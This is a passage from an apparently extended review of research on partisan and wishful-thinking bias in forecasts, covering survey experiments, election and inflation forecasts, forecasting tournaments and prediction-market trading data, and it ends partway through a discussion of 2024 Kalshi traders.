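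This design is cleverer than the gun-control table because few people have a prior opinion about the test. But their opinions about the two sides are enough to produce the result without motivated reasoning. For example, someone might be 80 per cent sure that their side is more open-minded, and think the test is as likely to be valid as worthless. A valid test would then put their side ahead with probability 0.8, and a worthless one with probability 0.5. If they hear that their side scored higher, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62 per cent, that the test is valid. If they hear that the other side scored higher, the probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29 per cent.

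### Messages that carry no information

Thaler avoids the problem by basing the evidence on each participant's prior belief. The 987 participants, all online workers, answered questions on nine political topics in June 2018. For one question, they saw the US murder and manslaughter rate for 2008 (54 per million people) and estimated the rate for 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency.

Participants first gave a guess that they considered equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was greater, or less, than their guess. The message came at random from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants estimated the probability that it came from True News.

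Someone who guesses 55 is saying that the truth is equally likely to be above or below 55. The message "greater than 55" is then equally likely to come from either source. This person should find both possible messages equally credible, regardless of how strong their views on crime are or how much they know.

In Thaler's experiment, participants rated a message 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true when it favoured their own party than when it favoured the other party. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics, and ratings of messages on neutral topics fell in between. The estimated gap ranged from about 4 points for people who barely preferred one party to 14 points for the most partisan. When Thaler repeated the experiment with new participants a year later, the gap was 7.1 points on questions with the original wording and 3.5 points on new or reworded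 ones.

The design still depends on the first guess being sincere and considered. If people guess hastily, then think harder when they see the message and remember more facts that suit their party, they will trust friendly messages more without being biased by them. Thaler found no sign of this in response times, which averaged 14.6 seconds for friendly messages and 14.8 for unfriendly ones.

### Intervals that should contain the truth half the time

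Thaler also measured calibration, which the experiments with tables did not. Participants gave a lower and an upper bound for each question, and the payment rule rewarded them for choosing bounds with a 50 per cent chance of containing the truth.

| Questions | Participants | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Political | All | 46.6% |
| Political | Partisans | 44.2% |
| Political | Moderates | 48.8% |
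| Political, repeat in 2019 | All | 44.1% |
| Own performance | All | 42.0% |
| A random number from 0 to 100 | All | 54.6% |

The intervals also contained the truth more than half the time on two other neutral questions, the latitude and longitude of the centre of the United States. People were therefore slightly too cautious on neutral questions and slightly too confident on political ones.

Even small differences in hit rate like these can reflect beliefs that are badly off-centre. Suppose a person's beliefs follow a normal distribution of the right width, but its centre has shifted toward the answer they prefer. The centre has to move by about half a standard deviation to reduce the hit rate from 50 to 44 per cent. On a yes-or-no question, a shift of that size would move a belief from 50 per cent to about 70.

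However, party loyalty was not the only reason people guessed wrong. The next table shows errors calculated from the average guesses that Thaler reports for each party's supporters. An error is positive if it is in the direction Thaler expected the group to prefer, and negative if it is in the opposite direction.

| Question | Answer | Republicans' guess | Democrats' guess | Republicans' error | Democrats' error |
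|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US murders per million, 2016 | 53 | 55.9 | 49.6 | +2.9 | +3.4 |
| Children leaving the poorest fifth, % | 64.9 | 30.2 | 22.2 | −34.7 | +42.7 |
| Callbacks for applicants with Black-sounding names, % | 6.45 | 12.3 | 8.1 | +5.9 | −1.6 |
| Violent crime in Germany after refugees arrived, per 100,000 | 228.2 | 287.6 | 239.0 | +59.4 | −10.8 |
| Scientists who say humans cause climate change, % | 87 | 75.2 | 85.4 | +11.8 | −1.6 |
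| Homicides a year in Australia after its gun law | 318.6 | 230.0 | 184.5 | −88.6 | +134.1 |
| Journalists who are Republicans, % | 19.8 | 36.7 | 41.9 | −16.9 | +22.1 |

On every question, Republicans' guesses were closer than Democrats' to the answer that suits Republicans. But US murders was the only question on which each group erred toward its own side. On the others, both groups erred in the same direction, sometimes by far more than the difference between them. For example, their estimates of how many poor children move up differed by 8 points, and both were at least 34 points too low.

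Errors that both parties share lower the hit rate on political questions regardless of party loyalty. This makes it hard to compare political questions with neutral ones, especially since there were only three neutral questions, one of them about a random number. Comparing partisans with moderates is safer because both groups answered the same questions. Partisans' intervals contained the truth 4.6 percentage points less often than moderates' did. In the repeat experiment, hit rates again fell as partisanship rose, but the relationship was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066).

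The hit rate was lowest on a question unrelated to political party, which asked participants to guess how many of 100 other people they had outscored. Only 42.0 per cent of their intervals contained the answer. Self-image can apparently distort calibration at least as much as party does, although this result comes from a single question.

### Paying people to be right

Some of these participants may have been adjusting their answers to favour their party, which survey researchers call expressive responding. Thaler paid for accuracy, but not enough to rule this out. A participant who believed a message had a 50 per cent chance of being true, but answered 60 to favour their party, lost an average of one point out of 100, worth about a cent at most.

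Thaler also uses participants' second guesses to argue against expressive responding, but they add little independent evidence that participants' stated trust in the message was sincere. Half of the participants guessed again after seeing the message, and they changed their guess more readily when it favoured their party. Thaler argues that someone who only wanted to make a partisan statement would have made it in the first guess and had no reason to go further. But participants had just said how far they trusted the message, so a second guess that ignored it would have looked inconsistent. Once Thaler controlled for stated trust, the party difference in second guesses disappeared.

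Other researchers have tested for expressive responding by offering money for correct answers. Bullock and co-authors (2015) and Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) used factual quiz questions on which the parties tend to disagree, and Kahan reports that payment reduced the disagreement. Bullock and co-authors concluded that the gulf in factual beliefs between the parties "may be more illusory than real". On their view, much of the gap in ordinary surveys comes from respondents shading their answers.

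The share of the gap that payment removes may understate or overstate the share due to shading. It understates it if the payment is smaller than what people gain by making a partisan statement. Thaler cites work by Bursztyn and co-authors (2020) showing that people will give up money in an experiment to express a political view. Using more than one level of payment would help separate shading from sincere disagreement because, under the shading formula, doubling the reward for accuracy halves the shading and leaves sincere disagreement unchanged. If the gap between two groups falls from 12 points to 8 when the reward doubles, the formula implies that shading fell from 8 points to 4 and that sincere disagreement accounts for the other 4 points at both reward levels.

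The share is too high if payment makes people say things they don't believe. Kahan suspects that this happened in the study by Bullock and co-authors, whose participants were online workers used to earning small sums for quick tasks. They may have given the answers they thought the researchers considered correct. For example, a Republican who doubts that humans are warming the planet can still guess that a university researcher believes it.

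Khanna and Sood (2016) offered participants payment for reading the gun-control table correctly, and numerate participants then gave fewer answers biased toward their own side. Kahan considers this the strongest of the payment studies because it tests how people handle new evidence rather than what they recall. It provides less evidence about whether participants answered sincerely. A partisan who stops at the quick and welcome reading of the table may believe it, and if payment leads them to do the division, their belief changes along with their answer. Payment could therefore reduce the bias in this task even if nobody had been knowingly misreporting their beliefs.

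Kahan also argues, against Bullock and co-authors, that the paid answers are the artificial ones, because nobody outside the laboratory pays citizens to be right about gun control. In his view, unpaid answers reflect the beliefs people live by. This argument is persuasive for voters but less so for forecasters, who often earn money or reputation by being accurate. Kahan accepts that people may process information differently when they act as professionals or investors. For forecasters, the paid answers are probably the better guide.

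### Known answers and lay judges

All of these questions already had answers, unlike forecasting questions, and this difference could make identity bias in forecasting either smaller or larger. It could be smaller because people may have heard their party's version of a familiar fact for years and repeat it from memory, whereas a new forecasting question may have no party line to repeat. Forecasters may also learn from seeing how their earlier predictions turned out, while Thaler's participants saw the correct answers only at the end. But bias could also be larger, because half remembering a fact limits how far people can stray from it, and forecasters have no answer to remember.

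Nearly all the participants were also members of the public, judging matters outside their work. In one experiment Kahan describes, judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public interpreted ambiguous statutes. The researchers varied the facts of each case so that the same legal question would appeal to different political sympathies. The answers of the public and the law students followed their sympathies, but those of the judges and lawyers did not, even though they also differed in their values. Kahan attributes the professionals' resistance to habits of judgement acquired through professional training and experience, and warns that these habits are unlikely to protect experts on questions outside their own field.

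## Experiments and surveys on forecasts of elections and economies

A forecast can eventually be checked against an outcome, unlike an opinion about gun control. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, argue that this restrains wishful thinking, by which they mean expecting an outcome more because you want it. A fan who predicts a win, for example, knows that the final score will show whether the prediction was right. Some people also keep their hopes low to soften a possible disappointment. Krizan and Windschitl consider the general evidence for motivated reasoning compelling, but call the evidence that wishes distort expectations "surprisingly thin".

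Surveys have long found that supporters expect their own side to win. In 1932, 93 per cent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win the US presidency, and 73 per cent of Herbert Hoover's expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking is one possible explanation, but the same news about a candidate can also make someone both like the candidate and expect a victory, and some voters back whoever they think will win. To show that the wish causes the expectation, researchers have to create the wish themselves, for example by promising people a prize if one team wins. Krizan and Windschitl reviewed only experiments that created a wish in a similar way.

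### Voters' forecasts of presidential elections

Researchers cannot assign voters to parties at random, so election surveys show how preferences and forecasts are correlated but not why. *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* (2012) has the advantage of using probabilities, with more than 19,000 people estimating each candidate's chances in individual states. Partisans gave higher probabilities to their own candidate. This bias was smaller among people with more education and numerical skill, the opposite of what Kahan's theory of numerate partisans would suggest.

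The average forecast was nevertheless very accurate. It beat the prediction market Intrade and the poll-based forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight, although a single election is weak evidence. Averaging helps when the two sides' biases cancel out. If Democrats overstate Barack Obama's chances in a state by 10 points and Republicans understate them by 10, the average forecast will be right if the sample has equal numbers of each, but 4 points too high if the sample is 70 per cent Democratic.

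In *Attempts to Debias Wishful Thinking in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Norris tried to reduce the bias in individuals by giving them better information. The day before the election, about 300 online workers said whom they wanted to win. Some then saw current polls, some saw predictions by five political experts, and the rest saw neither. All of them then said whom they expected to win. The share who expected their preferred candidate to win was 76 per cent with no information, 80 per cent with the polls and 77 per cent with the experts' predictions, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

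The polls favoured Hillary Clinton, so they gave her supporters no reason to change their minds, and Donald Trump's supporters are a better test. Among those who saw no information, 37 per cent expected Trump to win, compared with 53 per cent of those who saw polls favouring Clinton. With only 113 Trump supporters in the study, that difference isn't statistically significant either, but it gives no evidence that polls make people more realistic. Trump won, so the supporters who expected him to win were right.

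On the day before the 2020 US presidential election, psychologists offered Americans a dollar for correctly predicting the winner. Of the 329 who preferred one candidate, a third first imagined what someone with the opposite preference might be thinking. Another third did the same and also guessed whom that person would expect to win, while the rest did neither. Among Joe Biden's supporters, 86 per cent predicted that he would win, and 82 per cent of Donald Trump's supporters predicted that Trump would. Neither exercise noticeably weakened the link between preference and forecast. An earlier experiment, which paid nothing for accuracy, had found that considering an opponent's perspective did weaken it, but the 2020 results make an effect even a third as large unlikely.

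The participants understood that preferences affect other people's forecasts, but this did not make them doubt their own. Among those who had to guess the other side's prediction, 93 per cent of Biden supporters said that a Trump supporter would predict a Trump victory, and 74 per cent of Trump supporters said that a Biden supporter would predict a Biden victory.

### Asking who will win and who is more likely to win

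The wording of the question matters more than any of these exercises. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues compared asking which side will win with asking which side is more likely to win. The two questions ought to have the same answer.

In the first experiment with real contests, 269 students watched part of a women's college basketball game. A coin toss assigned each student a team, and students would get a candy bar if their team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but trailed the red team by one point. In a later experiment, 314 students followed an obstacle race in which Hobie Call led Cody Moat throughout. The researchers again assigned each student a runner at random. Students whose runner won would rate pictures of animals or winning athletes, and the others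 would have to write about an experience of losing.

The table shows the percentage of students who forecast a win for the side they had been given. Everyone saw the same contest, so if wishes had no effect, the two percentages in each row would add up to about 100. The last column shows how far their sum exceeds 100.

| Question | Students given the side in front | Students given the side behind | Effect of the wish |
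|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball: which team will win? | 76% | 74% | 50 points |
| Basketball: which team is more likely to win? | 71% | 31% | 2 points |
| Race: who will win? | 83% | 82% | 65 points |
| Race: who is more likely to win? | 85% | 44% | 29 points |
| Race: who is more likely to win, on a six-point scale? | 84% | 40% | 24 points |

Nearly all the difference between the questions came from students who supported the side that was behind. Most of them predicted that their side would win, but when asked about likelihood, most said the other side had the better chance. Supporters of the leading side had no such conflict, because the evidence favored the outcome they wanted.

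Park and colleagues think people hear a request for a prediction as leaving room for a hunch. In another of their studies, people imagined a coworker asking about a close football game and rated whether the coworker wanted a hunch or an assessment. Ratings leaned slightly more toward a hunch when the coworker asked who would win. Both questions offered a choice between two names, so the results cannot be explained by an older theory that a percentage scale leaves less room for guessing than such a choice. A further experiment ruled out the word "more" as the cause.

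Polls that ask which party will win, including YouGov's on the 2026 House election, therefore probably exaggerate the bias in voters' probabilities. In a close race, forcing a choice between two sides also magnifies small biases. If supporters' unbiased probabilities of their side winning are normally distributed around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, a 5-point bias towards their own side raises the share who predict it will win from 50 to 69 per cent. Asking for a numerical probability avoids both problems.

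Asking for likelihoods rather than predictions does not remove the bias altogether. In the race experiment, the students' wishes still affected both which runner they considered more likely to win and the numerical likelihoods they gave afterwards. In the 2020 election experiment, preferences correlated almost as strongly with stated probabilities (0.63) as with predictions of the winner (0.69). Those correlations would probably be high even without wishful thinking, because voters with different preferences also read different things and talk to different people. Such differences in information are less likely to explain the race result, since the students had all watched the same contest.

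### Argentina's economy under three possible presidents

Marino Fages (2024), in *Motivated Forecasts*, studied economic forecasts before Argentina's 2023 presidential election, in which the economy was the main issue. Prices were rising by about 12 per cent a month that September. The leading candidates were Sergio Massa, the economy minister; Patricia Bullrich, from the main opposition alliance; and Javier Milei, a far-right newcomer who proposed to "blow up" the central bank. In the week before the first round of voting, 1,162 students and alumni of a public university's economics school forecast inflation, unemployment, and the official and informal-market prices of a US dollar under each candidate.

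Every participant had a chance to win one of thirty $100 prizes. A random half could earn extra chances with accurate economic forecasts, and the other half with accurate forecasts on unrelated subjects such as football, the weather and the price of bitcoin. Both groups therefore had a reason to take part seriously, but only the first had a financial reason to be accurate about the economy.

The table shows two measures of how much a participant's forecasts varied between candidates. The range is the highest forecast minus the lowest. The preference gap is the forecast under the participant's least favourite candidate minus the forecast under the favourite. Lower numbers are better for all four indicators.

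| Indicator | Range, unpaid | Change with pay | Preference gap, unpaid | Change with pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal dollar (pesos) | 618 | −170 | 471 | −110 |
| Official dollar (pesos) | 290 | −80 | 158 | −67 |
| Inflation (points) | 57.1 | −8.2 | 46.1 | −4.2 |
| Unemployment (points) | 14.1 | −0.8 | 11.7 | −0.6 |

Payment reduced the range for the informal dollar by 28 per cent, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 274 pesos. The changes for inflation and unemployment were too small to distinguish from chance, but inflation forecasts did converge significantly among supporters of Massa and Bullrich when they compared those two candidates.

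The preference gap is the better measure of political bias, although Marino Fages did not preregister it. The range does not show direction, so it would also shrink if paid participants made fewer careless errors. The preference gap for the informal dollar fell by 23 per cent, which suggests that payment did more than reduce carelessness. Most of the narrowing occurred because participants became less pessimistic about the candidates they opposed.

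These figures measure gaps, not accuracy. A Milei supporter who expected the dollar to cost 500 pesos more under Massa may have been right, but nobody can check because Massa never became president. Voters may also have formed their preference from their forecast, since expecting lower inflation under Milei is a good reason to support him. Even unbiased voters would then show a preference gap. The random assignment of payment shows that part of the gap depended on incentives, but not that the paid forecasts were more accurate.

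The financial incentive was also weak. Prizes averaged about $2.60 per participant, and only the forecasts for the eventual winner could be scored. Someone who thought Bullrich had little chance of winning therefore had almost no financial reason to be careful or honest in their forecasts for her.

Half of the participants, again chosen at random, learned the true current figures before making their forecasts. This did not significantly narrow the gaps overall, except for unemployment, the indicator participants knew least about. Among those not paid for economic accuracy, learning the true figure reduced the range of unemployment forecasts by about 5 points. For the other indicators, people seem to have disagreed about what each candidate would do to the economy, not about its current state. Massa's supporters and opponents, for example, gave nearly the same figure for the current price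 of the informal dollar.

### Inflation forecasts that change sides

In the United States, partisan gaps in economic forecasts reverse when the other party wins the presidency. Farhart and Struby (2025), in *Knowledgeable Partisans and Inflation Expectations*, report median forecasts of inflation over the next year from the University of Michigan's consumer survey. In November 2022, under Biden, Republicans expected 6 per cent and Democrats 3. In December 2024, just after Trump's victory, Republicans expected no inflation and Democrats expected 5 per cent.

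A lasting difference between the two groups, such as age or where they live, cannot explain this reversal, but different beliefs about policy might. A Democrat who thought that Trump's tariffs would raise prices had a sincere reason to raise a forecast after the election. Still, the two medians in December 2024 were 5 points apart, so at least one group had to be wrong by a wide margin.

Farhart and Struby surveyed 1,000 Americans before the 2024 election to try to separate party loyalty from sincere beliefs. Republicans' forecasts of inflation over the next year were on average 2.9 percentage points higher than Democrats'. But Republicans' estimates of inflation over the past year were also higher, by 3.5 points, and someone who believes prices have been rising fast will expect them to keep doing so. About a third of the gap in forecasts remained once the analysis controlled for beliefs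 about past and long-run inflation and for personal circumstances.

That estimate of one third could understate the effect of loyalty. If Republicans exaggerated past inflation for political reasons, the analysis counted part of their bias as sincere belief. The estimate could also overstate the effect, because two people who agree about the past can still disagree about what the next president will do.

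The gap was largest among people who knew the most about politics, and it was not significant among partisans with little political knowledge. It was smaller among people who knew more about economics. Farhart and Struby think that people balance accuracy against loyalty when they answer, and that those who follow politics know better which answer suits their party. The pattern fits the idea that people shade their reported forecasts, but people who follow politics also hear more of their party's arguments and may believe them.

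### Patterns that might bring an electric shock

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on the fear of a painful or costly event, a stake in the outcome that has nothing to do with groups. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later, and in others a right tilt did. The answer did not affect the shock, so the best strategy was to report the tilt as accurately as possible.

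Participants identified 72.3 per cent of the safe patterns correctly, but only 68.6 per cent of those that could bring a shock. They also reported their confidence, under a payment rule that rewarded honesty. On average they put the chance that they had seen the dangerous pattern at 48.6 per cent, when the true frequency was 50 per cent. This bias of about 1.4 points towards the safe pattern occurred in a task with no social identity stakes.

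In three further experiments, the feared event was a loss of money, and accuracy was 4 to 17 points lower for patterns that could bring a loss. The bias was larger when the patterns were harder to read. When the researchers described the same sums as gains, the bias did not appear and people were slightly pessimistic, possibly because a bonus for correctly reporting a pattern with no gain would make up for the disappointment.

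Engelmann and colleagues began with a model of the kind that rivals Thaler's, in which people trade accuracy for comfort. It predicts that the difference in belief between safe and dangerous patterns will be

W = 2σqZ/(M + 2λ),

where σ is how strongly the person feels dread, q is the chance that a dangerous pattern brings a shock, Z is how bad the shock is, M is the prize for accuracy and λ is how hard it is to deceive oneself, which increases as the pattern gets clearer. The bias should therefore shrink when the prize for accuracy rises and grow when the feared loss does.

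The results gave little support to either prediction. The researchers raised the prize from €1 to €20 in the first experiment, from 10 pence to £8 in the second and from 5 pence to £10 in the third. With larger prizes, people took longer and said they concentrated harder, but they were no more accurate and no less biased. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but did not significantly increase the bias.

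In the fourth experiment, people saw 100 red and blue dots and had up to 40 seconds to decide which colour was more common, so they could improve their accuracy by counting. A larger prize reduced the bias among those who sometimes counted the dots, but not among the 53 per cent who never did. Those who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time and showed little bias with either prize. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that money reduces bias only if it leads people to collect better evidence, which makes a comforting belief harder to hold. They do not think it makes people weigh the belief against the money they could lose by being wrong.

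The result suggests that paying forecasters for accuracy will help most on questions where they can learn something useful by working harder. However, identifying a pattern during a few seconds of dread differs from forecasting an election during months of campaigning.

### Whether people believe their biased forecasts

If supporters name their own team only out of loyalty, they are shading their reports, and higher pay should reduce it. Suppose a fan gives their team a probability p of winning, gets a loyalty benefit worth v dollars from predicting a win, and earns a bonus of B dollars for a correct prediction. Naming their own team is worth pB + v on average, and naming the other team is worth (1 − p)B. The fan therefore names their own team whenever

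p > 1/2 − v/(2B).

If fans value loyalty to their team at $1 and a correct prediction earns a $5 bonus, they will predict a win whenever they think their team has more than a 40 per cent chance. With a $50 bonus, the threshold rises to 49 per cent, and nearly all the insincere predictions should disappear.

Norris describes an experiment in which Simmons and Massey offered American football fans either $5 or $50 for a correct prediction. About the same share predicted a win for their favourite team at each amount. Either many of them valued loyalty at far more than $50, or they believed what they said. The shock experiments also point to sincere belief, since raising the prize twentyfold did not significantly reduce the bias and the participants had no audience to impress.

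The basketball and race experiments are the best evidence that some biased forecasts are not sincere beliefs. Of the students supporting the trailing runner, 82 per cent predicted that he would win, but only 44 per cent of a similar group called him the likelier winner. Randomly assigned wording is unlikely to have changed what students thought about a contest they had all just watched, so many of those predictions must have expressed hope, or support for the runner, more than a judgement of the odds.

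Marino Fages treats the effect of payment in Argentina as evidence of motivated reasoning, but it could also reflect more honest reporting. But paid participants spent 31 seconds longer on the survey, so some may have thought harder and changed their minds, like the people who counted dots.

On balance, the bias in predictions of a winner comes partly from how people report their beliefs, and asking for probabilities instead removes much of it. The smaller bias that remains probably mostly reflects what forecasters actually believe. If so, rewarding honesty will not be enough to correct it, and forecasters will need better evidence or someone else will have to adjust their forecasts.

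## Records from forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Forecasting tournaments score people on many questions and show them their results, and prediction markets let traders profit by betting against a biased forecast. Both could reduce biases that remain when a single survey pays a bonus for accuracy. Tournament researchers have collected far more forecasts than any survey has, but they have mostly measured overall accuracy, and it is hard to tell from that whether people err toward their own side. Partisan bias is easier to see in the prediction market studies that examine individual traders.

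### Tetlock's political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock watched political advisers explain away their failed predictions about the Soviet Union. Tetlock (2007) recalled in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* that liberals had thought Ronald Reagan dangerously foolish, and conservatives had thought the Soviet Union would last for ever. Neither side seemed to learn much from being wrong.

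Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' forecasts and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives the total as about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes a typical question, in which the expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above 3.25 per cent. The experts did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome a one-third chance.

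According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the book it discusses reports that left-right ideology did not significantly affect experts' accuracy and that optimism about human potential affected it weakly. Moderates generally did somewhat better than extremists.

The left-right result doesn't show that experts are unbiased. Suppose left-wing and right-wing experts each overrate the probability of outcomes they like by 10 percentage points. On yes-or-no questions, this bias worsens both groups' expected Brier scores by 0.10² = 0.01, so their politics won't predict their accuracy even though all of them are biased. Moderates with no lean would score 0.01 better, which fits the small advantage Tetlock found for them. But extremists who were merely overconfident would also do worse than moderates. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need each side's signed errors.

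Thinking style predicted accuracy best. Tetlock called experts who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who combine many smaller ideas "foxes". Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own field. Tetlock and colleagues report that experts with a high need for closure (a strong wish for definite answers) were the most likely to exaggerate how far they beat chance on such forecasts and the most reluctant to admit mistakes. CXO Advisory, an investment research service that summarised the book, adds that extreme views seriously hurt hedgehogs but slightly helped foxes.

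These results don't measure identity stakes directly. A historian who explains every war by food prices is a hedgehog even if no colleague shares the theory, and a loyal party member can be a fox. If loyalty alone caused the errors, extreme views should have made foxes' forecasts worse too. The results fit better with political commitment doing the most harm to the forecasts of people who already interpret everything through one theory.

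Hedgehogs' response to bad news looks like motivated reasoning. Tetlock used the odds experts had stated beforehand to calculate how far they should have changed their minds after a surprise. According to Collins, foxes moved about 59 per cent of that distance and hedgehogs 19 per cent. If an expert should have cut their confidence in a theory from 80 per cent to 50, a typical fox would have ended at about 62 per cent and a typical hedgehog at about 74. Experts often excused their own failed predictions as near misses, but almost none made the same excuse for other people. However, a stubborn person with no group to please might behave the same way.

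These experts had little reason to adjust their forecasts to win approval, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and the study had no public winners or losers. Either they believed their forecasts or they were protecting their self-image. They also had little reason to work hard, so carelessness may explain some of their errors.

Because hedgehogs disagreed with one another, many of their errors cancelled out. The average of their forecasts was more accurate than 95 per cent of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes. The errors of a panel drawn from a single school would not cancel out in this way.

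*Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) reports an objection from the economist John Cochrane, himself a hedgehog, that Tetlock had asked the wrong questions. Cochrane reportedly argued that nobody can do well at unconditional forecasts, but that hedgehogs excel at conditional ones, such as how the economy would respond to a large stimulus. That may be true, but it is hard to check, for the same reason as the Argentine forecasts for losing candidates. Schools of economists also disagree most on conditional questions about policy, so a bias toward one's own school could do more damage there.

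### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock and Mellers later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* analyses 494,552 of its forecasts, made by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. On average, the forecasters were 65.4 per cent sure of the outcome they considered most likely and right 63.3 per cent of the time.

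Overconfidence was highest, at 4.3 percentage points, among people who worked alone without training. The worst errors came when forecasters claimed to be certain. They gave a probability of 100 per cent in 7.8 per cent of forecasts, and only 84 per cent of those came true.

The record is impressive, but few of the questions seem to have carried an identity stake for the forecasters, 78 per cent of whom were US citizens. The agency chose questions that were relevant to US policy and had uncertain outcomes. Published examples include whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would become pope, who would win Taiwan's presidential election, whether North Korea would test another nuclear weapon, and whether Chinese and Japanese forces would clash in the East China Sea. Most Americans could give any answer to these questions without upsetting their friends. A question about whether the United Nations would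 recognise a Palestinian state is a possible exception, although even people who cared deeply about it could probably agree on how the vote would go.

The project's main measure of overconfidence would also miss a partisan lean. The forecaster in the earlier example, who leaned to party A, gave A a 90 per cent chance in the first five contests and a 30 per cent chance in the last five. They were therefore 70 per cent sure of B in the last five, and their average confidence across all ten was 80 per cent. Their favourites won eight of the ten contests, so the measured overconfidence is zero, even though every forecast was 10 points too favourable to A.

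A full calibration curve would show the miscalibration, because outcomes given 90 per cent and outcomes given 70 per cent both happened 80 per cent of the time. It would not show the direction of the bias, because a forecaster who leaned towards B by the same amount would produce an identical curve. To find the direction, researchers would have to record which side each forecaster favoured and then compare the signed errors.

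No published analysis of tournament data appears to do this, or to compare scores on charged and neutral questions. It would be difficult even with the Good Judgment Project's data. If 20 of the 344 questions were charged, then by the formula used earlier for signed errors, researchers could reliably detect only a lean of about 31 points or more.

Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes (2019) asked instead whether taking part in a tournament makes people's political views more moderate. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization*, they argue that tournaments push people to turn stark political claims into probabilities and then track how accurate they are. They found that people who forecast US domestic events held less polarised views than people who did not forecast.

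Forecasting may have moderated these forecasters' views, but people with moderate views may also be more willing to spend months making forecasts. Those who hate seeing their side lose points may never join or soon quit. Moderate views also do not guarantee good calibration, because someone can soften their opinion of a policy and still overrate their party's chances.

### How biased traders can produce fair prices

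Suppose a candidate's true chance of winning is 60 per cent, so a contract that pays one dollar if the candidate wins is worth about 60 cents. The candidate's supporters think the chance is 75 per cent and keep buying. A neutral trader can sell to them at any price above 60 cents and expect a profit. As long as neutral traders have enough money to keep selling, the price will stay close to 60 cents, no matter how biased the supporters are.

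*Wishes, expectations and actions* (Forsythe, Rietz and Ross, 1999) reviews evidence from the Iowa Electronic Markets and a similar market at the University of British Columbia. The contracts it covers paid out in proportion to a party's share of the vote or seats. In four large North American election markets, the final prices missed the results by an average of only 1.75 percentage points.

Traders in two election markets were partisan. In the UBC market on Canada's 1993 election, supporters of the New Democratic Party had 17.4 per cent of their investment in the party's contracts, compared with 4.9 per cent for all traders. In Iowa's 1988 presidential market, 78 per cent of George Bush's supporters thought he had won the last debate, but only 20 per cent of Michael Dukakis's supporters agreed. After the first debate, traders who thought Bush had won moved money into Bush shares, and those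 who thought Dukakis had won moved money out of them.

Forsythe and colleagues explain the accurate prices with the "marginal trader" hypothesis, which holds that a few unbiased traders set the price. In the 1988 market, they counted 22 of the 192 traders as marginal because they regularly offered to buy or sell near the current price. These traders were all men, invested more than twice as much as the others and earned higher returns. The table shows the average number of shares that each group bought per active day in the last three weeks, minus the number it sold.

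| Traders | Shares | Bush supporters | Dukakis supporters | Gap toward own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Bush | +0.10 | −0.49 | 0.59 |
| Marginal | Dukakis | −2.21 | +0.26 | 2.47 |
| Others | Bush | +1.18 | −1.49 | 2.67 |
| Others | Dukakis | −0.84 | +2.11 | 2.95 |

The gaps are statistically significant among the other traders but not among the marginal ones, which Forsythe and colleagues take as evidence that marginal traders were unbiased. That is plausible for Bush shares, but for Dukakis shares the marginal traders' gap was nearly as large as the other traders' and fell short of significance only because the estimate was so noisy. The definition of a marginal trader may also favour the hypothesis, since a strong partisan who thinks a share is far too cheap will usually accept the current price instead of making an offer close to it.

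A laboratory experiment suggests that a market cannot correct a bias that all its traders share. Participants traded Blue and Green certificates, which paid 1,000 francs of play money, worth 50 cents, if their colour came up. Everyone knew that Blue had a 30 per cent chance and Green 70 per cent. In some rounds, every trader would also receive $2 if a particular colour came up. That colour's price rose in nine out of ten cases, by an average of 85 francs, equivalent to 8.5 percentage points. However, this was a single session, and the participants were not pricing carefully, since they usually paid more than 1,000 francs in total for a Blue and a Green certificate, which together were certain to pay exactly 1,000.

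### Traders in the 2024 presidential election

In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) tested the marginal-trader hypothesis on a far larger scale. The US exchange Kalshi gave them anonymous records of its election trades from 4 October to 5 November 2024. The records did not include traders' politics, so they used how people in each trader's home zip code had voted as a proxy.

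The table groups traders by how many trades they made. The last column gives an estimate of how much more of their money traders would put on Republican positions if they lived in an entirely Republican zip code rather than an entirely Democratic one, controlling for age and sex.

| Number of trades | Share of traders | Share of trading volume | Effect of a Republican zip code |
|---|---|---|---|
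| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 51 points |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 56 points |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 30 points |
| More than 100 | 5.3% | 93.3% | 8 points |

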